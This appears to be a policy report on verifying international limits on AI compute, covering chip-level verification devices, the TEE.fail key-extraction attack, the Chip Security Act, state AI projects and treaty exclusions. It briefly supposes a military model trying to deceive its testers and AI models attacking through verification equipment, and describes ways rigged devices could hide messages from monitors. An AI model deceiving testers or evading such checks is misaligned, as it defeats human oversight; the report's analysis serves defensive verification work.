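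Technical AI verification still needs much development. By what the institute calls optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on it. Experiments are also expensive, since one advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and an ideal prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions.

American leadership might make foreign governments less willing to trust the results. The institute acknowledges this but considers speed more important than broad international involvement. Reduced trust seems a serious drawback in technology that rivals would use to check each other's secret sites. The British and Norwegian engineers designed their information barrier together so that both sides could trust it.

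The institute also recommends a separate government facility for protecting model weights, built as far as possible to SL-5, a security level meant to withstand the most capable states. It keeps the two projects separate because a data centre can't be both fully verifiable and fully secure. Some verification equipment could give spies, disloyal employees or the AI models themselves new ways to attack the system. The institute does not think adding this equipment would compromise commercial data centres, because their security is already far below SL-5. Adding it to a classified site built to SL-5 could weaken security more.

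## Would armed forces accept verification devices on their AI chips?

Compute accounting depends on records that the host's own computers produce. A rival would trust the records more if the chips, or equipment attached to them, produced evidence that the host could not alter. A function in or attached to an AI chip that reports, proves or limits what the owner does with it is called a hardware-enabled mechanism. No international agreement yet requires one, so no armed force has accepted one under an agreement. Any account of how officers would respond to these devices is mostly prediction, although a 2025 dispute between China and the chip company Nvidia gave some idea of what they might say.

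### How the main designs work

A location check measures how long a signal takes to travel. A server at a known place (a "landmark") sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

d = 200 × t ÷ 2 kilometres.

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark, or 1,500 if the signal might have travelled by radio, which is faster. A smuggler can make the chip look further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The smuggler could still extract the key and put it in another computer near the landmark. The check is also too coarse for some purposes. If the government in the example moved chips from its site to a secret building 50 kilometres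 further from the landmark, the reply would take only half a millisecond longer, which ordinary network delays could hide.

Nvidia already sells a similar system, Fleet Intelligence, which uses server data and signal delays to infer whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* describes it as software on the customer's servers that reports to a cloud service run by Nvidia, with no tracker or remote switch built into the chip. The Foundation for American Innovation supports location checks but concedes in *The Chip Security Act* that software alone is easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would need much more research.

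A trusted execution environment can show which program a chip ran. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip. When a program starts, the chip computes a hash of it, encrypts the program's data in memory, and uses the key to sign a statement containing the hash. An inspector who has already examined a program that counts operations could use this statement to confirm that the host had run that program and no other.

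Companies already sell such environments, but the technology was slow to reach large clusters. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) noted that the versions on AI chips did not yet support work spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the keys that sign the statements. With those keys they could also defeat the checks on Nvidia's protected AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, which Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against. Devices used to verify a treaty would need that protection, because the host owns the servers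 and can put its best engineers to work on them.

For this reason, Petrie and colleagues propose a stronger device in work commissioned by ARIA, a British research funding agency. Their "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee" puts the AI chip, its memory and a second chip, called the guarantee processor, in a tamper-proof enclosure. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this processor, which can read it, encrypt it and sign statements about it. The processors in a cluster can combine their counts into one claim, for example that a model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure. If anyone breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the keys. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version would work, but expect early versions to be less secure.

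A network recorder stays outside the chips, where an optical splitter on a cable sends a copy of the light to a sealed box. The box keeps hashes or random samples to compare with the host's declarations. The quantity of data is a problem. If each of the 100,000 chips has a 400-gigabit network port, as is common for such chips, together they could send 5 petabytes a second, or about 430 exabytes a day. Recording only what enters and leaves the cluster is much easier, but the inspectors then have to infer what happened inside from re-runs. Splitters are ordinary equipment, but complete recorders that both sides could trust are still at the research stage.

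| Design | What the rival receives | Can it work behind an air gap? | Can it stop the chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | A timed reply | Only with a landmark inside the site | Only if combined with a lock |
| Trusted execution environment | A signed statement of which program ran | Yes, if someone carries the statement out | Not by itself |
| Flexible guarantee | A signed claim about the work | Yes, but software updates have to get in | Yes, if the parties choose |
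| Network recorder | Hashes, or a verdict after a re-run | Yes, if the recorder stays inside | No, if it only copies the signal |

### Could an enemy switch off the chips in a war?

An armed force would probably worry first that the devices could let someone else take control of its AI systems. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, observe that if a country's military consists largely of AI systems, whoever controls those systems in practice controls the country.

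Acceptance depends on whether the device can stop the chips from working or only report what they do. A recorder that copies the signal in a fiber-optic cable cannot stop the traffic, and the host can unplug it on the first day of a war. The rival would notice that the reports had stopped, but the chips would keep working.

Some proposals would have the guarantee processor block the AI chip from working without a regularly renewed operating licence or when it is far from a landmark, or block a large training run until several states approve it. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the enclosure could destroy the chip after a break-in by blowing microscopic fuses. They keep the circuit that does this separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

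Software updates are a weaker point because they could give a rival a slow way to shut down the chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block its chip unless the owner installed an update every three months or so. Suppose each update needed the rival's approval, and the rival withheld it when a war began. A classified site that had spread its updates evenly over the three months would lose the use of half its chips within about 45 days and all of them within 90.

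An agreement could let the host approve its own updates, provided every report identified the software version. The rival would then learn of a change but could not prevent it. Petrie and colleagues also describe baseline rules under which the devices would always have to allow some work. Armed forces might still prefer a device with no blocking function, since they could not be certain the rules would hold in a war.

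The rival would lose fairly little by giving up blocking at a declared site. Aarne and Petrie argue that blocking at selected data centres generally adds little to reporting, because a state willing to break the rules openly could move the work to other chips. The main exception is that a blocking device could keep a model's weights from leaving approved machines, while a report could at best show that they had left.

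### Hidden channels and air gaps

A device that reports to a rival might also leak secrets. The host can reduce this risk by delivering the messages itself, on a fixed schedule and in a form it can read. But some kinds of digital signature contain random-looking numbers, in which a rigged processor could hide information. These hidden messages would be far too small to copy a model's weights, but a single one could reveal a building's location. The host could merge all the reports into one before releasing it, or require a type of signature that contains no numbers the device can choose.

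Aarne and Petrie think military data centres could remain entirely air-gapped, with only minimal statements of compliance leaving. An inspector might give the host a new random number at the gate. The host would take it inside and bring back a signed statement containing it, which would show that the statement was new. A location check could not work this way, because it measures signal delays far shorter than the walk to the gate. A landmark inside the building would solve that problem, but the host would then have another of the rival's machines to guard.

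Updates are harder to reconcile with an air gap than reports are, because updates bring software in. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010, although the plant's control computers had no internet connection. The worm probably arrived on a portable drive. The host would want to examine every update before installing it, which is another reason for the host to control the timing.

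### New weaknesses and distrust of the maker

Security officials would also object that any added function gives an attacker something else to attack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* makes this argument against location checks on American chips. The argument is stronger against a guarantee processor, because it can read everything its chip receives and sends.

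However, the same processor could encrypt everything leaving the chip, so a spy who tapped the network could not read it. Armed forces might want that protection even without a treaty, and Petrie and colleagues expect demand for better model security to drive much of the development. The device's quality would determine whether it made a site safer overall. Aarne and Petrie are sceptical of commercial designs, because manufacturers hurry to release new chips and buyers can rarely judge their security. They prefer open designs that outsiders can examine, such as OpenTitan's.

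A published design can still contain a deliberate flaw. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards, one of them a method for generating random numbers. They suggest that two hostile blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and that the device would lock if their outputs differed. In their illustrative figures, this might raise the cost of the security hardware from about 5% to 10% of the chip's price. It would make a hidden leak harder, but it could bring back the off-switch, because a rival that had secretly designed its processor to give wrong answers on a certain signal could lock every chip at the site.

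Checks at the factory would help against large-scale cheating. Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one device in a thousand thoroughly. If 1,000 devices were rigged and the tests always exposed a rigged one, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With a single rigged device, the chance would be 0.1%. That is probably good enough for the rival, since the host would have to compromise thousands of chips to hide a large training run. It is less reassuring for the host, because Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that one rigged device might be enough to extract a powerful model. Assigning devices to buyers at random would make it harder to get a rigged device into a particular site.

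### What the reports would reveal in a crisis

Even a device that worked only as intended could reveal military activity, since an armed force might use far more inference during a crisis. A device that gave a single yes-or-no answer about training, at the same time each month, would hide such an increase much better than one that recorded each job.

The reports would still put some pressure on a state preparing an attack, because stopping them to hide its work would alert its rival. Diplomats, though probably not military planners, might see that as a benefit, since a state that meant no harm would have a reason to keep reporting.

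If armed forces refused devices on most of their chips, they might still accept a few for testing finished models. Aarne and Petrie suggest this for a period when devices are scarce. The government could load a classified model onto a few trusted machines, run an agreed test and release only the result, leaving its other 100,000 chips unmodified. The test might show that the model lacked a dangerous ability, but it would not show whether the site had trained other models.

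### China and the H20

The H20 was a less powerful AI chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The agency cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions on exported chips, and claims by American experts that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either function.

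Nvidia denied it, and a few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that built-in kill switches would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes Nvidia's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." That August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had discouraged companies from using the H20, particularly for government and national-security work.

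China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so security may have been only part of the reason. But officials treated a foreign chip as suspect for sensitive work even though its maker denied that it had a tracking function. They would presumably be more suspicious of a chip that openly contained one, at least if an American company had designed it alone. The dispute is weaker evidence of how they would react to a device that Chinese engineers had helped to design.

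### The Chip Security Act

The American proposal that worried Beijing was U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), an anti-smuggling bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May. It would have required exported AI chips to have location verification within 180 days of the bill becoming law. It would also have required the Commerce and Defense Departments to study ways of verifying what chips were computing and of altering chips that someone had obtained illegally. A foreign government could reasonably read this study requirement as interest in a remote off-switch.

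Later versions are milder. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own bill on 26 March 2026 (Congressional Budget Office, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, 2026). The revised text would accept regular audits or sworn statements in place of electronic location checks. It also states that the section does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a location-based lock, or physical changes to the chip. Manufacturers could still add kill switches under this text, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the act "explicitly forbids" them.

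The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the requirements in March as new, untested and possibly unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said that Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account.

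In November the bill gained support after reports about Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore that American authorities are investigating for suspected smuggling to China. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the Senate's version of the defence bill already included the act and that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. By 1 December, House leaders of both parties supported adding some chip restrictions to the final version (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

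On 30 November Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company will make physical checks after delivery. Nvidia has not said what happens to customers who refuse. It also signalled that it was open to government limits on exporting advanced AI chips to American adversaries. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* called this a notable shift, since the company had long resisted tighter export controls.

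Congress had not passed the act by 3 December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes an advocate of the measures who saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip proposals would pass. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced processors to verify a licence before connecting, a blocking design that the current act avoids.

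The June text does not exempt military or intelligence users by name. American armed forces hardly need an exemption, because the text excludes all chips inside the United States, including those in classified data centres. It also excludes chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, which would cover many of the chips in weapons. The Commerce Department could waive the rules, but only after finding, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security.

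An allied armed force that imported American AI chips for a data centre would not be automatically excluded in this way. It might have to accept audits or location checks from a friendly country long before anyone asked it to accept them from a rival. In an agreement between rivals, the American armed forces would have to accept on their own chips what the act would impose only abroad.

### Data centres and weapons

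Aarne and Petrie think verification devices may matter even more at government and military data centres than at commercial ones. The devices' records could support compute accounting there. With commercial developers, outsiders could also compare each published model with a recorded run. They could not do this for a classified model that the government never releases, so the records would have to cover almost all the computing done at these sites.

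Such records could also help the host. If a military model tried to deceive its testers, the government might want to warn its rivals, who might suspect a trick to make them slow down. Aarne and Petrie suggest that signed records of the incident would make the warning more believable. They also suggest that a biological laboratory could show it was only analysing dangerous data, not training a powerful model on it. This would work only if the data could not leave the laboratory for processing elsewhere.

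Putting the devices inside weapons would be much harder. A government might want to show that its drones require human approval before an attack, or that they follow certain laws of war. Someone would first have to translate those commitments into rules that a processor can check. The rival would then have to confirm that the device controlled the drone, without learning much about the rest of it. Someone would also have to ensure that nobody could replace the chip with an unrestricted one in a war, which Petrie and colleagues call a very difficult problem.

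Verification devices suit data centres better than drones. A data centre stays in one place, inspectors can return to check the seals, and replacing 100,000 chips takes time. Drones disperse, lose contact and are sometimes captured, and enemy engineers could then take the device apart. A blocking device that failed in combat could also get people killed immediately, while a fault at a training site would usually only delay the work.

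Armed forces would therefore be more likely to accept a device at a site used only for training, especially a recorder that they could disconnect. Even a device that only reported would offer little reassurance inside weapons, because a government could stop the reports or swap the chips when fighting began. Aarne and Petrie think such reporting could still be stable in peacetime if both sides wanted it and each could stop its own reports when the other did.

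States might instead get some assurance about weapons from devices at data centres. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a data centre's devices could release a civilian model only to approved devices at other civilian sites, which would keep it out of weapons. A government would want the opposite for a military model, which it would train partly to send to the armed forces.

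## Does a single state project make computing power easier to monitor?

A government could go further than classifying one site and bring most of its country's frontier computing into a single state project. A rival would then deal with one host instead of dozens of companies. The project would almost certainly help the government monitor how its own country's chips were used. The benefit to a rival is less clear, because the government would also take over evidence that companies, customers and suppliers now keep separately. Little research addresses this question, so the arguments on both sides rest mostly on reasoning about how each arrangement would work.

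### What form could a project take?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" its top recommendation. The programme would race to acquire artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in secret during the Second World War. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, write that it is not entirely clear what an AI version would involve.

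Some people want the government to own the AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not be left to oligarchs. Others want the government to own only part of each company. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% stake in the large AI companies. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites the Financial Times as reporting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated 5%. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) reports that in November Trump said he had thought about taking a stake in Nvidia, and notes that the government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

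In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend such stakes for their civic benefits. The R Street Institute replies that even part-ownership would mean officials decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accuses Republicans of hypocrisy. This debate is mostly about money and competition. A government that owned 5% of a company would not control its chips, and might learn little more about them than other shareholders do.

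The Defense Production Act lets the US government direct companies without owning them. Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, make companies accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). Presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that officials could use the act to reserve so much computing power for a state project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The paper concedes that this use of the act is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

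The act probably does not let the government seize a data centre. Berg and Ho assume that officials could use the act to requisition power plants, but Taxpayers for Common Sense, an American budget watchdog, points out that Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress.

Officials have recently treated the Defense Production Act as a way to threaten AI companies. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic drop limits on military uses of its models. Lawfare reports that the administration then apparently dropped the idea and designated the company a supply-chain risk instead. In November, Pentagon leaders reportedly discussed using the act to press Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Tom's Hardware's *US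 defense officials considered using Cold War law* quotes a person familiar with the talks as saying officials could "force Nvidia to shift more of its production to military projects". Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* reports that a Pentagon official denied the conversations had happened.

Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, objects that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention. The act is also an unreliable basis for an international commitment. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) gave 30 September 2026 as the expiry date for most of its powers. Trump invoked part of the act on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production,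 refining*, so at least that part was evidently still in force. If an agreement relied on the act to make companies declare their chips, another lapse could leave the government unable to compel them.

In a consortium, the companies would continue to exist and would work under contract. Harris and Harris (2025) recommend a version of this in *America's Superintelligence Project*, after interviewing more than 100 specialists. Most of the energy, defence and national-security experts they interviewed thought the government would manage the project's daily operations badly. They therefore propose that the companies do the technical work while a government department, probably Energy, supervises it and closely monitors its security. Investors could earn returns on models that were safe to sell. According to Inc. Russia, Altman described an international version to OpenAI's staff in October 2026.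 The large laboratories would merge into, or work under, a single body modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN. That body would supply AI models to its member states.

Government control could also grow gradually, without any merger. Some analysts call this soft nationalisation and think it more likely than a Manhattan Project, because buying or seizing companies this large would be expensive, hard to defend in court, and possibly bad for research. A government could instead place officials inside laboratories, set security rules, approve large training runs and restrict customers, and take over a company only as a last resort. The events of 2026 fit this description fairly well. One example is the June export directive, and another is Trump's national-security memorandum, which called for deeper partnerships with AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security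 agencies to move faster on AI*). In China, Harris and Harris cite reports that DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports because they might know state secrets, and that a provincial party committee had to screen prospective investors.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer the public, civilian-led Apollo programme as a model. They warn that a secret military project would concentrate power, increase public suspicion and encourage a race with China. An open programme would also give a rival much more information to check.

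### How large could it be?

Berg and Ho, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, estimate that an American project could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That would be about 500 times the size of the largest run as of July 2025, when they published. They assume that the government pools the private sector's chips, and that annual spending reaches a share of the economy similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak (about $122 billion or $244 billion today).

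By extending the trend in Nvidia's sales, they arrive at 27 million H100-equivalents. If each delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, as in the example, then in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the project could perform

27,000,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 9 × 10^28 FLOP.

Berg and Ho also assume that the chips would calculate with shorter, less precise numbers, which doubles their speed and brings the result close to 2 × 10^29.

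The number of chips no longer looks far-fetched, since estimates by Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress together imply about 20 million H100-equivalents in the United States.

Berg and Ho's estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts looks too low. That is more than New York City uses on average, but it allows only 0.27 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Google's Omaha site needs about 1.2 kilowatts for each, which Epoch AI expects to fall to 0.44 by late 2028. At 0.44, the project would need about 12 gigawatts. At Omaha's present ratio, it would need 32 gigawatts, or about 136 sites of Omaha's size. A single project would therefore probably have many sites, like the Manhattan Project, whose main sites were in three states.

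Berg and Ho do not predict that a project will happen. They note that a war over Taiwan could cut the supply of chips, and that the experiments needed before a very large run take time. But they estimate that pooling existing resources alone would give the largest American project four or five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year. Consolidation could therefore make an agreement more urgent even if it made monitoring easier.

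It would also make the example's threshold badly out of date. A project with 27 million chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two and a half hours, using 0.12% of its quarterly chip-time. Inspectors relying on compute accounting would need almost 3,900 samples, instead of 12, to have a 99% chance of drawing a false record. They would need roughly as many in total if the same chips belonged to hundreds of companies and each company was checked separately.

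### Why one project might be easier to monitor

A single state project could make inspections considerably simpler because the government would be the only owner. With private owners, American officials may need a separate criminal warrant for each one who refuses consent to a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that owned the project also could not blame a company for missing records or a locked door.

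A single state project could also keep one inventory of chips. Private chips pass through distributors, cloud providers and second-hand buyers, and inspectors can lose track of them at each sale. If every frontier chip went from the factory to a state project, inspectors could compare one delivery list with one register. Governments are already trying to influence where companies put their chips. In November Trump threatened a "huge tax" on companies that build data centres outside the United States, according to LB.ua's *Дональд Трамп пригрозив запровадити величезний податок для компаній* (2026). Keeping chips at home would at least mean that monitors needed the cooperation of fewer other countries.

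If a state project left little computing power in private hands, unusual sites would be easier to recognise. Suppose an agreement limited private clusters to 1,000 chips and required the state to declare all of its clusters. A rival that found an undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips would know the agreement had been violated without having to learn what the chips had computed, much as a single banned missile proved a breach of the INF Treaty.

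The project might also develop the verification equipment. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dedicated branch to study hardware-enabled mechanisms and work with other countries on standards. Harris and Harris see a similar opportunity, though they think tamper-proof monitoring is years away and that any arrangement relying on trust in China is unacceptable for now. A state project would at least let engineers test their devices on real frontier work.

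### Why it might be harder

A private data centre leaves records with outsiders. Its customers have bills, its lenders want to know what they are financing, and auditors check what it owns. A company that wanted to hide 10,000 chips would have to make all these records agree. A state project that served no customers and paid for everything from a secret budget would have far fewer outsiders to deceive. With only one project, researchers would also stop moving between competing companies, which is one way information about frontier work gets out.

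State control of the chip supply would remove another independent check. A rival can now compare a manufacturer's sales with the chips that buyers declare. If the government used the Defense Production Act to direct the manufacturer's output, the same officials could control both figures. A foreign manufacturer would preserve some of this check because it would know how many chips it had shipped, but the government could still classify where they went.

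The sites would probably be more closed. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes how a project might protect its model weights from a leading intelligence service. The data centres would be heavily fortified, perhaps with thick concrete walls or underground rooms, and their computers would be air-gapped. The designers would also have to hide patterns in power use and electromagnetic emissions that might reveal a model's design to a spy. Inspectors might want to measure some of the same signals. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study on securing model weights, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules need cover only small groups working directly with the weights. If so, a project could leave other areas more open to inspection.

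Harris and Harris want the project to conduct offensive operations against rival AI programmes from the beginning, as well as protect itself. They expect the race to consist largely of each side sabotaging the other. A rival planning such operations could use a list of declared sites to choose targets. Concentrating the country's best chips in one place would make them easier to inspect but also easier to sabotage, so the government might spread them over many smaller sites and refuse to disclose the locations.

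It would also be hard to keep different kinds of work apart in a large project. Leaving chips idle between training runs would be wasteful when intelligence analysts or weapons designers could use them. If they did, Daley warns, an inspector who checked the training would also be close to other secrets. A project that took nearly all the country's chips would have to run commercial services on them too, or shut those services down.

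### The same 100,000 chips, twice

Suppose the government owns all 100,000 chips in the example and keeps them at one classified site. Now suppose instead that ten companies own 10,000 each, at ten sites, and use them for both their own research and paying customers. The total computing power is the same.

| | One state site | Ten private sites |
|---|---|---|
| **To declare** | One location and one owner | Ten locations, ten owners, and chips rented to others |
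| **To count** | 59 servers opened at random on one visit | 59 servers drawn at random from all ten sites, on up to ten visits |
| **To explain** | 9 million chip-days a quarter, from government records | The same total, partly supported by customers' bills |
| **Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP** | 29 days | About 290 days at one site, or at least 29 days with all ten working together |

Inspectors would have to open the same number of servers in either case, because they are looking for 5,000 missing chips among 100,000. A single state site would save them travel and nine sets of negotiations, and it is easier to detect from outside. Each private site would draw about 15 megawatts, close to the level below which satellite detection becomes unreliable, although a company that wants customers is unlikely to hide its site.

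A run at the threshold takes 2.9 million chip-days, and one private site has only 900,000 in a quarter. At least four companies would have to work together to finish a banned run in that time, and employees at any of them might report it. One company could finish the run alone within a year, but it would have to use almost 80% of its chip-time for that year, and its customers would probably notice. At the state site, one director could order the run without needing anyone else's chips.

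Customers' bills could narrow the search further. If bills accounted for 80% of the chip-time, the ten companies would have 1.8 million chip-days left in a quarter, too few for a run at the threshold. At 60%, they would have 3.6 million left, which is enough. But a bill shows who rented the chips and little about what the chips computed. A front company could rent them for the government, or a genuine customer could train a banned model itself. Bills are useful evidence only if inspectors can also establish that the customers are real and that no group of them rented enough chips for a large run.

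A single state project could be spread across ten separate classified sites owned by the government, and this arrangement would be the hardest for the rival to monitor. The rival would have to find ten smaller buildings, and would have no customers or competing companies to confirm what happened inside them.

### Who would see more?

Consolidating AI development into a single state project would make it much easier for a government to monitor its own country's computing power. One former researcher told Harris and Harris that the American government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs". Harris and Harris suggest that China, which is free to spy on American companies, may at times know more about OpenAI's most advanced work than the American government does. That is hard to verify, but a government that does not know which chips its companies have can hardly declare them accurately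 to a rival.

A reporting law could achieve much of this without a state project. President Biden's 2023 executive order used Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which covers information-gathering, to make companies report their large training runs. It also asked them to report any cluster in one data centre with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second. The state site in the example would just have reached that threshold, but each of the ten private sites would have had only a tenth of the required speed. A lower threshold would cover the private sites too, but would create more paperwork.

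Even within government, some people might not know what a state project was doing. Vice-President Harry Truman learned the details of the Manhattan Project only after he became president in April 1945. If the officials who dealt with foreign inspectors lacked clearance for part of an AI project, they could unknowingly sign a false declaration. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends internal auditors and a board with binding authority over the project. Both would need access to every compartment to prevent this.

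Consolidation would help a rival monitor computing power if the government declared every site, kept military work off the chips used for training, and limited how much computing power remained in private hands. The rival would also need a source of information that the government did not control, such as sales records from a foreign chip factory. Without these conditions, the rival would probably know less after consolidation, even though the government would know more.

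Partial consolidation could be especially hard to monitor. If a state project took a fifth of a country's 27 million chips, inspectors would have to monitor 5.4 million at classified sites and 21.6 million in private hands, and watch for chips moving between the two. A rival might be better off if the government gradually gained control over separate companies instead, provided that it used its influence to collect accurate records and did not classify them.

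If a government intended to merge its companies' computing power, the best time to count the chips would be before the merger, while the companies, their suppliers and their lenders still held separate records. Inspectors could use those records to establish a baseline, then check later deliveries, transfers and scrapped chips against it. It would be much harder to establish the original number once the project had taken over the records along with the chips.

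## Would an agreement leave classified AI work out?

Chip counts and sample re-runs can help only if an agreement covers the classified sites. Negotiators can avoid the problem of verifying those sites with a national-security exclusion, a clause that lets a state exempt certain sites or activities from inspection. The main international rules on AI so far exclude military work entirely, while nuclear agreements contain narrower exclusions.

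### Existing AI law

The EU AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems that are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether an army or a private contractor does the work. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a human-rights treaty that opened for signature the same year, says that "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." It also lets a state leave out activities that protect its national security, provided those activities comply with international law.

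Under the AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP on the European market must notify the European Commission, assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. If a European government trained the same model only for its armed forces, the exemption would apply and the Commission would receive none of this information. Because the exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for such purposes, a company that sells one system to both an army and hospitals still has to follow the act.

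Neither text is an arms-control agreement, and the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, so the exemptions are weak evidence that the same governments would refuse inspectors under an agreement with a rival. But negotiators who copied the usual wording would exclude the sites that a rival most wanted to check.

### Submarine fuel and paragraph 14

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to have nuclear weapons, but it does not forbid other military uses of nuclear material, such as submarine reactors. Paragraph 14 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard safeguards agreement sets out how a state can withdraw material from inspection for such a use.

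The state must first tell the agency about the activity. It must make clear that it has not promised to use this material only for peaceful purposes, and that it will not make weapons from it while inspections are suspended. The two sides must then agree on an arrangement that specifies, as far as possible, how long or in what circumstances the exemption applies. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The agency's agreement covers only matters such as timing and reporting, and may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

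No state has yet withdrawn material in this way. Canada considered it in the late 1980s, then cancelled its submarine plan. Australia may be the first, under AUKUS, its 2021 partnership with Britain and the United States. Australia plans to buy American nuclear-powered submarines from the early 2030s and later to build its own to a design shared with Britain. The submarines' fuel is highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in weapons.

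In 2023, Australia opened talks with the agency on an arrangement. It has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the programme, and its partners are to supply sealed reactors that never need refuelling. The agency's director-general, Rafael Grossi, has said he will submit the arrangement to its Board of Governors. China objects that the transfer would violate the purpose of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and wants all the agency's members to discuss it. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment worries more about the precedent, because a less trusted country could later withdraw uranium for a submarine and use it for a bomb.

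### The American exclusion

The United States accepted the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol in 2009, except where it would give inspectors access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States" or to related places and information. The US government alone decides when to use this exclusion, and the agency cannot appeal. In the law that put the protocol into effect, Congress also prohibited declaring or inspecting any current or former Defense or Energy Department site that has direct national-security significance.

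When officials leave a place out, inspectors get neither a declaration nor a visit, and they may never learn of the omission. The protocol also allows managed access, under which the United States would at least have to answer the inspectors' question.

The exclusion has mattered little to the agency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, so inspectors there have no banned weapons programme to find. The United States accepted the protocol mainly to encourage other countries to do the same. An AI agreement would limit the United States itself, and the same clause could then keep inspectors from finding a violation.

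### Why an exemption is a larger gap for AI

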